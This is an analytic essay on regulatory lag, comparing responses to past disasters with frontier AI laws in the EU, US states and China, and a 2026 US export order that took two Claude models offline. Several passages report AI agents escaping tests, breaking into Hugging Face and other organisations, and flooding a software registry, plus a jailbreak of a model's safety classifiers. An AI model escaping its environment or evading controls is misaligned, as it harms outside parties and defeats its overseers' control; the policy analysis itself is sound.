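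The FDA had very thin legal grounds for seizing the product. Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, but "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained no alcohol. The agency therefore made its 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding. According to Ballentine, if Massengill had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

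On 16 November the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture, which then housed the FDA, for a full account of the poisonings, according to a chronology of FDA history. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the Tulsa reports.

The bill was much older than the disaster. It had languished in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's own history, *Part II*. Measuring a lag from the first proposal rather than the disaster usually shortens it, but here makes it about six times longer. Ballentine adds that legislators had settled most of their disagreements by 1937, so by the time of the poisonings they needed little more than a reason to vote on the bill.

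In response to the poisonings, Congress added a section to the old draft requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. This section took effect the day Roosevelt signed the Act, while most of the other provisions took effect a year later. It was in force well before thalidomide arrived, and Ballentine credits it with sparing the United States a disaster like those in Germany and England.

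### Deepwater Horizon: a moratorium in weeks, a full rule in six years

The blowout of 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Ten days later President Obama told the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, to report on safety measures the government could adopt before investigators had found the cause. Salazar reported on 27 May, and the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Calls for New Safety Measures for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2010) announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Nobody yet knew why the blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed.

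Salazar did not need a new law, because a 1953 statute already gave his department authority over offshore drilling. The moratorium took effect on 30 May and halted work on 33 rigs, according to the Oil Spill Commission's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Wells already producing oil kept operating.

Several companies, mainly offshore service firms, sued over the moratorium on 7 June, and a federal judge granted an injunction against it on 22 June, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). It had been in force for 23 days. On 12 July the Department of the Interior issued new suspensions. Its *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* describes them as based on drilling configurations and technologies, whereas the first moratorium was based on water depth. Salazar lifted the suspensions in October, ahead of schedule, on condition that operators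 could show they had equipment available to contain a blowout.

The halt also affected drilling outside its formal scope. The department still allowed drilling in shallow water but issued only 12 permits for it in the six months after the blowout, compared with about 12 a month before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010). Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana blocked a White House nominee to protest the suspension.

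The department had meanwhile written a binding interim rule on the integrity of wells and the equipment for controlling them. In May Salazar had promised it within 120 days, and it appeared after 140, on 14 October. BOEMRE's *The Drilling Safety Rule* (2010), a fact sheet from the agency then responsible for offshore drilling, said the rule would take effect immediately on publication. The agency could act this quickly because it used an emergency procedure that let it issue the rule first and invite comments afterwards. It published the final version in 2012, after companies had been working under the interim rule for two years.

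The fuller well-control rule took much longer. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which the department set up in 2011 to police offshore safety, proposed it on 17 April 2015, almost five years after the blowout. BSEE published the final rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), a year later. Most of its provisions took effect in July 2016, but companies had two to seven years to comply with some of them.

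Of the 72 months before publication, 60 passed before BSEE proposed the rule. During those years, four groups of investigators reported, the department broke up its old offshore agency, and the oil industry wrote a new standard for blowout preventers, which BSEE then made compulsory. BSEE also held meetings and workshops with industry. After the proposal, it took 12 months to consider more than 176 public comments and finish the rule.

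The deadline for one promised requirement slipped by about ten years. In May 2010, Salazar announced that within a year all operations would need two sets of blind shear rams, which cut through the drill pipe and close the well. The 2016 rule gave operators of subsea blowout preventers until 2021 to install dual shear rams. The gap was smaller in practice, since BSEE noted that companies were already building rigs to the industry standard and had refitted many older ones.

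The early rule's effect is harder to judge. BSEE reported eight losses of well control in 2013 and seven in 2014, about the same rate as before the disaster. In one, a fire burned for more than 72 hours and destroyed the rig, though all 44 workers escaped. These counts are not adjusted for the amount of drilling or the severity of each incident, and BSEE was using them to argue for a further rule. Even so, they give little reason to think the 2010 rule had solved the problem.

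In May 2019, before the five- and seven-year deadlines had passed, BSEE revised the well-control rule under a different administration from the one that had issued it. BSEE said in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019) that it was following orders from the President and the Secretary of the Interior. When a rule has a long compliance period, a new administration may change it before it fully applies.

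### How long ordinary rules take

Disasters put unusual political pressure on regulators, so their everyday pace is a useful comparison. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to get from the first public sign of work on a standard to the final version, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal and 39 after.

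The fastest of the 58 rules was OSHA's 1989 update to its exposure limits for hazardous substances, which took 15 months, but a court later struck down the whole update. The slowest, on scaffolds at construction sites, took from 1977 to 1996.

Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or the courts set deadlines for nine of the standards, which took an average of 55 months to issue. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Part of the difference may reflect which standards received deadlines, and Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedural steps.

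OSHA is slow even compared with other American regulators. Courts require it to show that each standard is technologically and economically feasible in every industry affected, which can mean visiting many workplaces whose owners can refuse entry. The experts GAO interviewed also blamed shifting priorities and the procedural requirements that Congress and presidents have added since 1980.

American legal scholars call this condition "ossification". Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, doubted that it was widespread. They measured how long the Department of the Interior took to finalize rules that it had proposed and opened to public comment between 1950 and 1990.

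| Share of rules final after | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| One year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Two years | over 90% | about 90% |

Rule-making clearly slowed, but the typical rule still took less than a year. Only 17 rules, fewer than 1%, took five years or more. Agencies also explained their rules better in the later period. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer public comments in detail.

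Two other studies by Yackee and Yackee reached similar conclusions. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that they could generally issue rules fairly quickly. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) drew on a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders, whose answers suggested that the states also issue many rules, and quickly.

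In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) made two main objections to the Interior study. First, it measured time only from the proposal, when much of the work was already over. He cited a study of 90 air-pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Second, the Interior study mixed routine rules with important ones. Pierce accepted that agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly, but argued that ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes.

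Both sides are largely right, because they are describing different rules. The Interior Department's rules included hunting regulations and decisions about endangered species, few of which involved anything like a dispute with a major industry. GAO's figures and the well-control rule support Pierce on the time before a proposal. His estimate that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years is much weaker, since it applies a ratio from contested air-pollution rules to a very different set of rules. He also conceded that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of economically significant rules. A rule on frontier AI would almost certainly be contested and expensive, so the years that Pierce and GAO describe are a better guide to its timing than the months that the Yackees report.

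Courts are not the only cause of delay. Pierce's own example of efficient regulation is the board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. Judges could not review its decisions, but it still needed up to five years to take all the necessary measures.

### The disasters that drop out

The table makes governments look faster to regulate than they are, because it leaves out disasters that no rule followed, which have no lag to measure.

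In 1937, while the elixir was still in the news, FDA chief Walter Campbell named several such cases, none of which had led to a new drug law. Dinitrophenol, a drug that had been on the market for some years, had killed and blinded patients and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage, and thyroid and radium preparations had poisoned other patients.

The elixir's solvent has continued to kill people, with very different legal results. *Cough syrups*, a medical article on child deaths in The Gambia, lists poisonings in Haiti, where at least 80 people died in 1995 and 1996, and in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria during the 1990s. After another outbreak in Panama in 2006, the FDA issued nonbinding guidance on testing glycerin, an ingredient that the solvent can contaminate. The American case of 1937, which led to a statute in ten months, therefore shouldn't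 be taken as typical.

Leaving out disasters that never led to a major rule could make the typical delay look shorter than it was. Half of the ten disasters in the table had a major rule within about 14 months. If there were also ten comparable disasters that never led to one, it would take 26 months, the longest delay in the table, for half of the 20 to have a rule. With one more such disaster, fewer than half would ever have a rule, so there would be no median. Nobody has a complete list of disasters, so the true proportion that led to major rules is unknown.

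The studies of ordinary rule-making have the same weakness. GAO left unfinished OSHA standards out of its average, including one on silica dust that OSHA staff had been working on since 1997. Yackee and Yackee excluded the roughly 12% of proposals that agencies had withdrawn or abandoned.

Existing drafts also make the lags look shorter. The drug bill passed in 1938 was five years old by then, and Ballentine notes that the 1962 amendments were already pending in Congress when thalidomide made the news. In such cases the lag covers only the time legislators took to pass an existing bill, so a government starting without a draft would probably take longer.

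A statute may also only begin the rule-making. In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year. Yackee and Yackee found that the Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, then proposed 44 in three years. After the Colgan Air crash, Congress passed its act in 18 months, but the aviation regulator took another three years to publish the detailed rule on pilots' qualifications.

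The ten cases still show that governments can act quickly. A legislature with a draft ready and an angry public can pass a binding law in three to 12 months, and one without them has often taken a year and a half to a little over two years. Detailed technical rules have commonly taken three to seven years. These ranges cover only disasters that led to rules, so they set no upper limit on the wait.

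### How far emergency measures outran rules

Emergency measures usually came much faster than lasting rules. Federal officials sent instructions to nuclear plants four days after Three Mile Island and to airlines nine days after the first 737 MAX crash. The lasting rules took 510 and 790 days. After Deepwater Horizon, the drilling moratorium took 40 days, the interim rule 177 and the well-control rule 2,201. In October 2022 Indonesia temporarily banned all liquid medicines the day after news broke that 99 young people had died of kidney failure.

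Enron is the exception, because the securities regulator's order came only about a month before the statute. An accounting fraud has no equivalent of a rig to shut down, and investors had already lost their money by the time they learned of this one.

The fastest responses came from officials who already had the necessary power, or from companies that chose to act. But legal power is not always enough. OSHA can issue emergency standards without its usual procedure, but as of a 2012 GAO report, it had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too difficult to assemble. It relied on inspections and education for urgent hazards instead. The FDA's power over the elixir depended on one word on the label, and a judge blocked the first drilling moratorium after three weeks.

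An emergency measure can also be quick but too weak. In its November 2018 directive, the US regulator told 737 MAX pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor made the nose pitch down, but it let the planes keep flying. Four months later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. The regulator grounded the model three days later, after many other countries had done so.

Unlike the moratorium, the grounding of the 737 MAX lasted almost until the permanent response was in place. American airlines could not fly the plane with passengers for about 20 months, until the regulator approved a redesign in November 2020. The new certification law followed a month later. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime, and few passengers wanted to fly on the MAX.

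## Laws written for frontier AI in Europe, the United States and China

Governments wrote most of their AI laws without a disaster to prompt them, so the lag is measured from the first proposal. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, four months after it published the first draft. The last parts of the AI Act will apply more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

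### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" purposes, such as helping police judge whether someone will reoffend. A model that can write essays, code and legal advice has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the draft. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. Legislators then added a section on general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

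Slow negotiations helped the EU. If it had adopted the 2021 draft of the AI Act within a year, it would have had to amend the law to cover ChatGPT.

| Date | Stage | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force, but its duties start later | 39 |
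| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 75 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI inside regulated products | 87 |

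The Act's duties for frontier AI took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, but the Commission can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

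A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, but Meta declined. METR's (2026) comparison of frontier AI laws lists the code's reporting deadlines: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must also send the Commission a report on each new model before selling it in the EU.

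For the first year the Commission could not fine a company that ignored these duties, and this affected compliance. In March 2026 an official at the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that was already mandatory (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The EU's lag for frontier models was 63 months from the proposal to the date fines became possible, or 44 months if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

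The high-risk rules have taken longer still. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the rules by 16 months or more. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. EU institutions can therefore legislate in 250 days when they face a deadline, though in this case they did so mainly to give companies more time.

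The amendments did not change the duties on systemic risk. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and a slower pace. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that EU law had already required much of this for a year.

### Whether the EU can halt a model

The European Commission can ask a company to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate", according to its *Article 93* page. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

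This is standing authority, but it is not designed for quick action. Article 93 sets no timetable, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. If the company refuses, the Commission's remedy is a fine, which requires separate proceedings. The rules for those proceedings, in force since 10 August 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, let a company see the file and answer preliminary findings. Even a successful recall would apply only to the EU market, so the company could keep using the model internally and selling it elsewhere.

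The Commission had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall of an AI model by late November 2026. It described informal talks as a "first tool of choice" in an official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office sent companies requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted by Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

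In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission was still questioning them on 24 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), 114 days after it gained its powers.

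Staffing may be part of the reason. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission may also have seen no need for a recall, since the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests and withdrawing a product from customers would not have prevented them.

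### What American states require

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than any of the state laws that followed. The bill, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers, among other things, to be able to promptly shut down every copy of a covered model under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 because he considered it too burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations helped shape a milder bill, SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

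New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of SB 53. All three apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start | Can officials halt a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models, report incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Yes, by a request backed by fines |
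| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, summarise risks from internal use every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE | As in California, with a more detailed framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2027, framework and audits 1 January 2028 | No |

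All three laws centre on a framework in which a company writes down how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. The state can fine the company for breaking those commitments, up to $1 million per violation in California. The laws also protect employees who report dangers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has few ways of finding violations and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

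The California legislature removed several provisions from SB 53 before passing it, including independent audits that would have started in 2030 and a power for the attorney general to adjust a definition by regulation (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Illinois has since adopted audits that will start in 2028. The auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, but the law does not require them to judge whether its models are safe.

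None of the three laws lets officials order a model offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills that followed OpenAI's July 2026 incident, addresses this gap. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general block a model, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's, and METR's summary of the final law mentions no such power. The law will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature's vote.

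Illinois forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the penalty is only $1,000 a day. For a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, a year of penalties would come to less than 0.1% of revenue.

### How China wrote rules within months

China can regulate AI quickly when it does not need a new statute. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Providers had to tell users when content was synthetic and label it.

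China's regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, adopted them in May and brought them into force on 15 August, 258 days after ChatGPT's release. The EU took 44 months from that release to reach enforceable rules.

China's regulator could move quickly because it issued both sets of rules under its existing powers, without waiting for the legislature. It also called the 2023 rules "interim measures", which made later revision easier to justify. The US Department of the Interior took a similar approach after Deepwater Horizon, when it issued its interim drilling rule in under six months. Under the Chinese measures, regulators can also order a provider that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service. Like the EU's rules, the measures focus on services offered to the public and mostly do not cover internal research.

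China's regulator moved quickly but did not anticipate ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats the 2022 rules as a striking case of rapid obsolescence. He argues that their basic provisions were inadequate for the mass adoption of generative AI, and that even the term "deep synthesis" became outdated, so the 2023 measures had to use the more familiar "generative AI".

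He is right about the term, but the 2022 rules lasted better than he suggests. They already covered question-and-answer dialogue by name, so chatbots were within their scope. Their main duty, labelling synthetic content, has also become more common elsewhere. The EU began requiring labels on deepfakes only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). China needed a second set of rules because millions of people had started using the technology and officials wanted further controls on it, not because the first set had failed.

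Even China's pace is slow compared with current models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about fivefold in 258 days.

### Delay in Washington

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, even as the states and other countries converge on published safety frameworks.

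*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including executive orders, agency guidance and bills, passed or not. The last major activity on each document fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model classified the documents by the risks and economic sectors they covered, and the researchers compared the results with a survey of 272 experts.

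Several of the documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and the longest took 664 days. Hung and colleagues contrast this with the release of GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a new version of GPT does not make any of the three examples out of date. The 664-day example is a section of a flood-forecasting law that creates a research fellowship in hydrology and mentions machine learning as a possible topic. The other two concern AI training for government purchasing staff (445 days) and measures against human trafficking (435 days). The study also gives no average delay, so it does not establish how long a typical AI law takes. Like most studies of rule-making, it can measure the time taken only for proposals that succeeded.

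Only 123 of the dataset's 684 documents, or 18%, mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and 40 described specific measures in any detail. Nine mentioned the risks of AI agents interacting with one another, and one covered them in detail. The dataset mostly leaves out laws that do not name AI, which may still apply to some of these harms. For AI-specific federal rules, though, much of the delay comes before anyone has proposed a rule.

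### The value of waiting

Some writers think governments should not try to close the gap. Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a "real option" to regulation in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. A real option is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment later, and it has value because the company may learn something in the meantime. Rinehart argues that a regulator has the same option and gives it up when it passes a rule. A premature rule can get governance wrong, so the benefit of acting now has to exceed the value of staying flexible.

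He adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and also cites consumer protection law, product recall powers and past court cases.

A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now, or wait a year and find out whether the rule is a good one. Let p be the chance that it is good, B the yearly benefit of a good rule, K the yearly cost of a bad one, and T the number of years before legislators repeal a bad one. Acting now gains an extra year of benefit if the rule is good, and costs K for T years if it is bad. Acting now is therefore better when

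pB > (1 − p)KT

If B equals K and the rule has an 80% chance of being good, acting now is better than waiting as long as legislators can repeal a mistake within four years. Congress took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from its 1958 ban on carcinogenic food additives, and waiting would have been better with a T that long. The EU amended the AI Act in 250 days, which favours acting now. The case for waiting is therefore strongest in legislatures that rarely revisit their laws.

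The argument for waiting is weaker for frontier AI for two further reasons. Some harm during the year of waiting may be irreversible, which makes B much larger. Waiting also has value only if the government learns something, and companies may keep what they know to themselves. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report to the AI Office a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Rinehart himself writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is a good argument for laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, whose main purpose is to make companies report what they find.

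The usual reply to Rinehart is that a statute can set lasting duties and let officials update the technical detail, which shortens T. The AI Act does this in several places. The European Commission can revise the compute threshold without a new law, and it says the set of models with systemic risk may change as the technology does. For high-risk uses, legislators gave the Commission less power than Emborg, writing on Verfassungsblog, had wanted. It can add uses within the areas the Act lists, such as law enforcement, but cannot add areas.

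In California, by contrast, each company updates its own framework, and the law binds the company to the current version. The details can change as fast as the models do, but the company decides what the framework says. A developer that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to report.

### Which provisions aged badly

Definitions of what counts as an incident went out of date fastest. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a set purpose and did not adapt it when they added general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents damaged nothing physical,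 and LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

OpenAI reported the break-in anyway. By then, the Commission had issued guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. The reply to Rinehart relies on quick updates of this kind. However, the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, so a company that preferred the literal reading could still argue for it.

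California's definition of a reportable incident worked less well. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the developer judges that this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company may not fit any of these categories. Such an attack happened less than seven months after the law took effect, and under a later executive order, state officials must recommend a new definition.

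The pace of AI does not fully explain this failure. The legislature knew that models might escape control, since SB 53 names that risk, but it set the reporting threshold too high. A similar law written slowly could have had the same flaw. The legislature had also removed a power to adjust a definition by regulation. That power might have made at least some updates quicker, though it covered different wording.

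Rules that apply only to products on the market have also become outdated. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before selling them. Lawyers told Constantin that this puts testing outside the Act. LawAI is less sure, since some scholars think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. This uncertainty matters more as companies do more with unreleased models. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

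The general duties have lasted better. A duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to an agent in 2026 as well as to a chatbot in 2023. Whistleblower protections and the Commission's power to recall a model also apply to both, since neither depends on how the model works. But the record is short, and courts have hardly tested these provisions. A vague duty can last for years because nobody has tried to enforce it against a company that disputes its meaning.

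LawAI has proposed changes to SB 53 that would keep its duties but broaden what triggers them. Developers would have to report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone suffered harm. State officials could add new categories by regulation. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, because a fixed compute threshold may miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. LawAI would also let the state demand records and testimony, since SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

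## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

None of the three American state laws gives officials the power to take a model offline. The federal government drew that power from a 2018 export statute. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting who could use its two newest models, and the company withdrew both worldwide less than five hours later. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

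### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology or copying the model's abilities and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

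In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of tasks. It also said that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible.

| When (US Eastern time, 2026) | What happened |
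|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and tells it to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
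| Friday 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| Wednesday 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Most of the times of day given here come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relied largely on unnamed officials and people close to the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the letter.

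The accounts differ over a 90-minute deadline. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government set it in the 1 p.m. call, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Nolan also reports that the company had 90 minutes, but does not say which message set the deadline, and Anthropic's statement that evening does not mention one. Anthropic missed the deadline either way. Ninety minutes from the call was 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, and 90 minutes from the letter was 6:51 p.m., about three hours before users lost access.

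A more important disagreement concerns the morning. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while Nolan's source said the company had received no earlier word of a national security threat. Both could be true if the first calls were about the jailbreak and nobody described it as a national security threat. But Anthropic had most of a day to respond by the official's account, compared with an hour and a half by the company's.

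Detection took a little over two days from the release, the decision took most of another day, and compliance took less than five hours. The letter was itself the rule, so rule-making added no time. Even after Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator took four days to issue instructions. The comparison somewhat favors the Commerce Department, which in June was reacting to a warning rather than an accident.

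### A private letter in place of a public rule

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which allows his department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or make the letter public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public restriction.

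Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The restriction therefore covered a Canadian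 living in Texas and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Officials may have intended this result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block the model for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The earlier phone calls support that reading, because officials had asked the company to take the models down rather than screen its users.

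The legal basis was plausible but weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about such users, but found no precedent for extending the restriction to every foreigner.

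It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because someone who sends the model enough questions can train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. If that possibility does not make sharing a program a controlled release,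 it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

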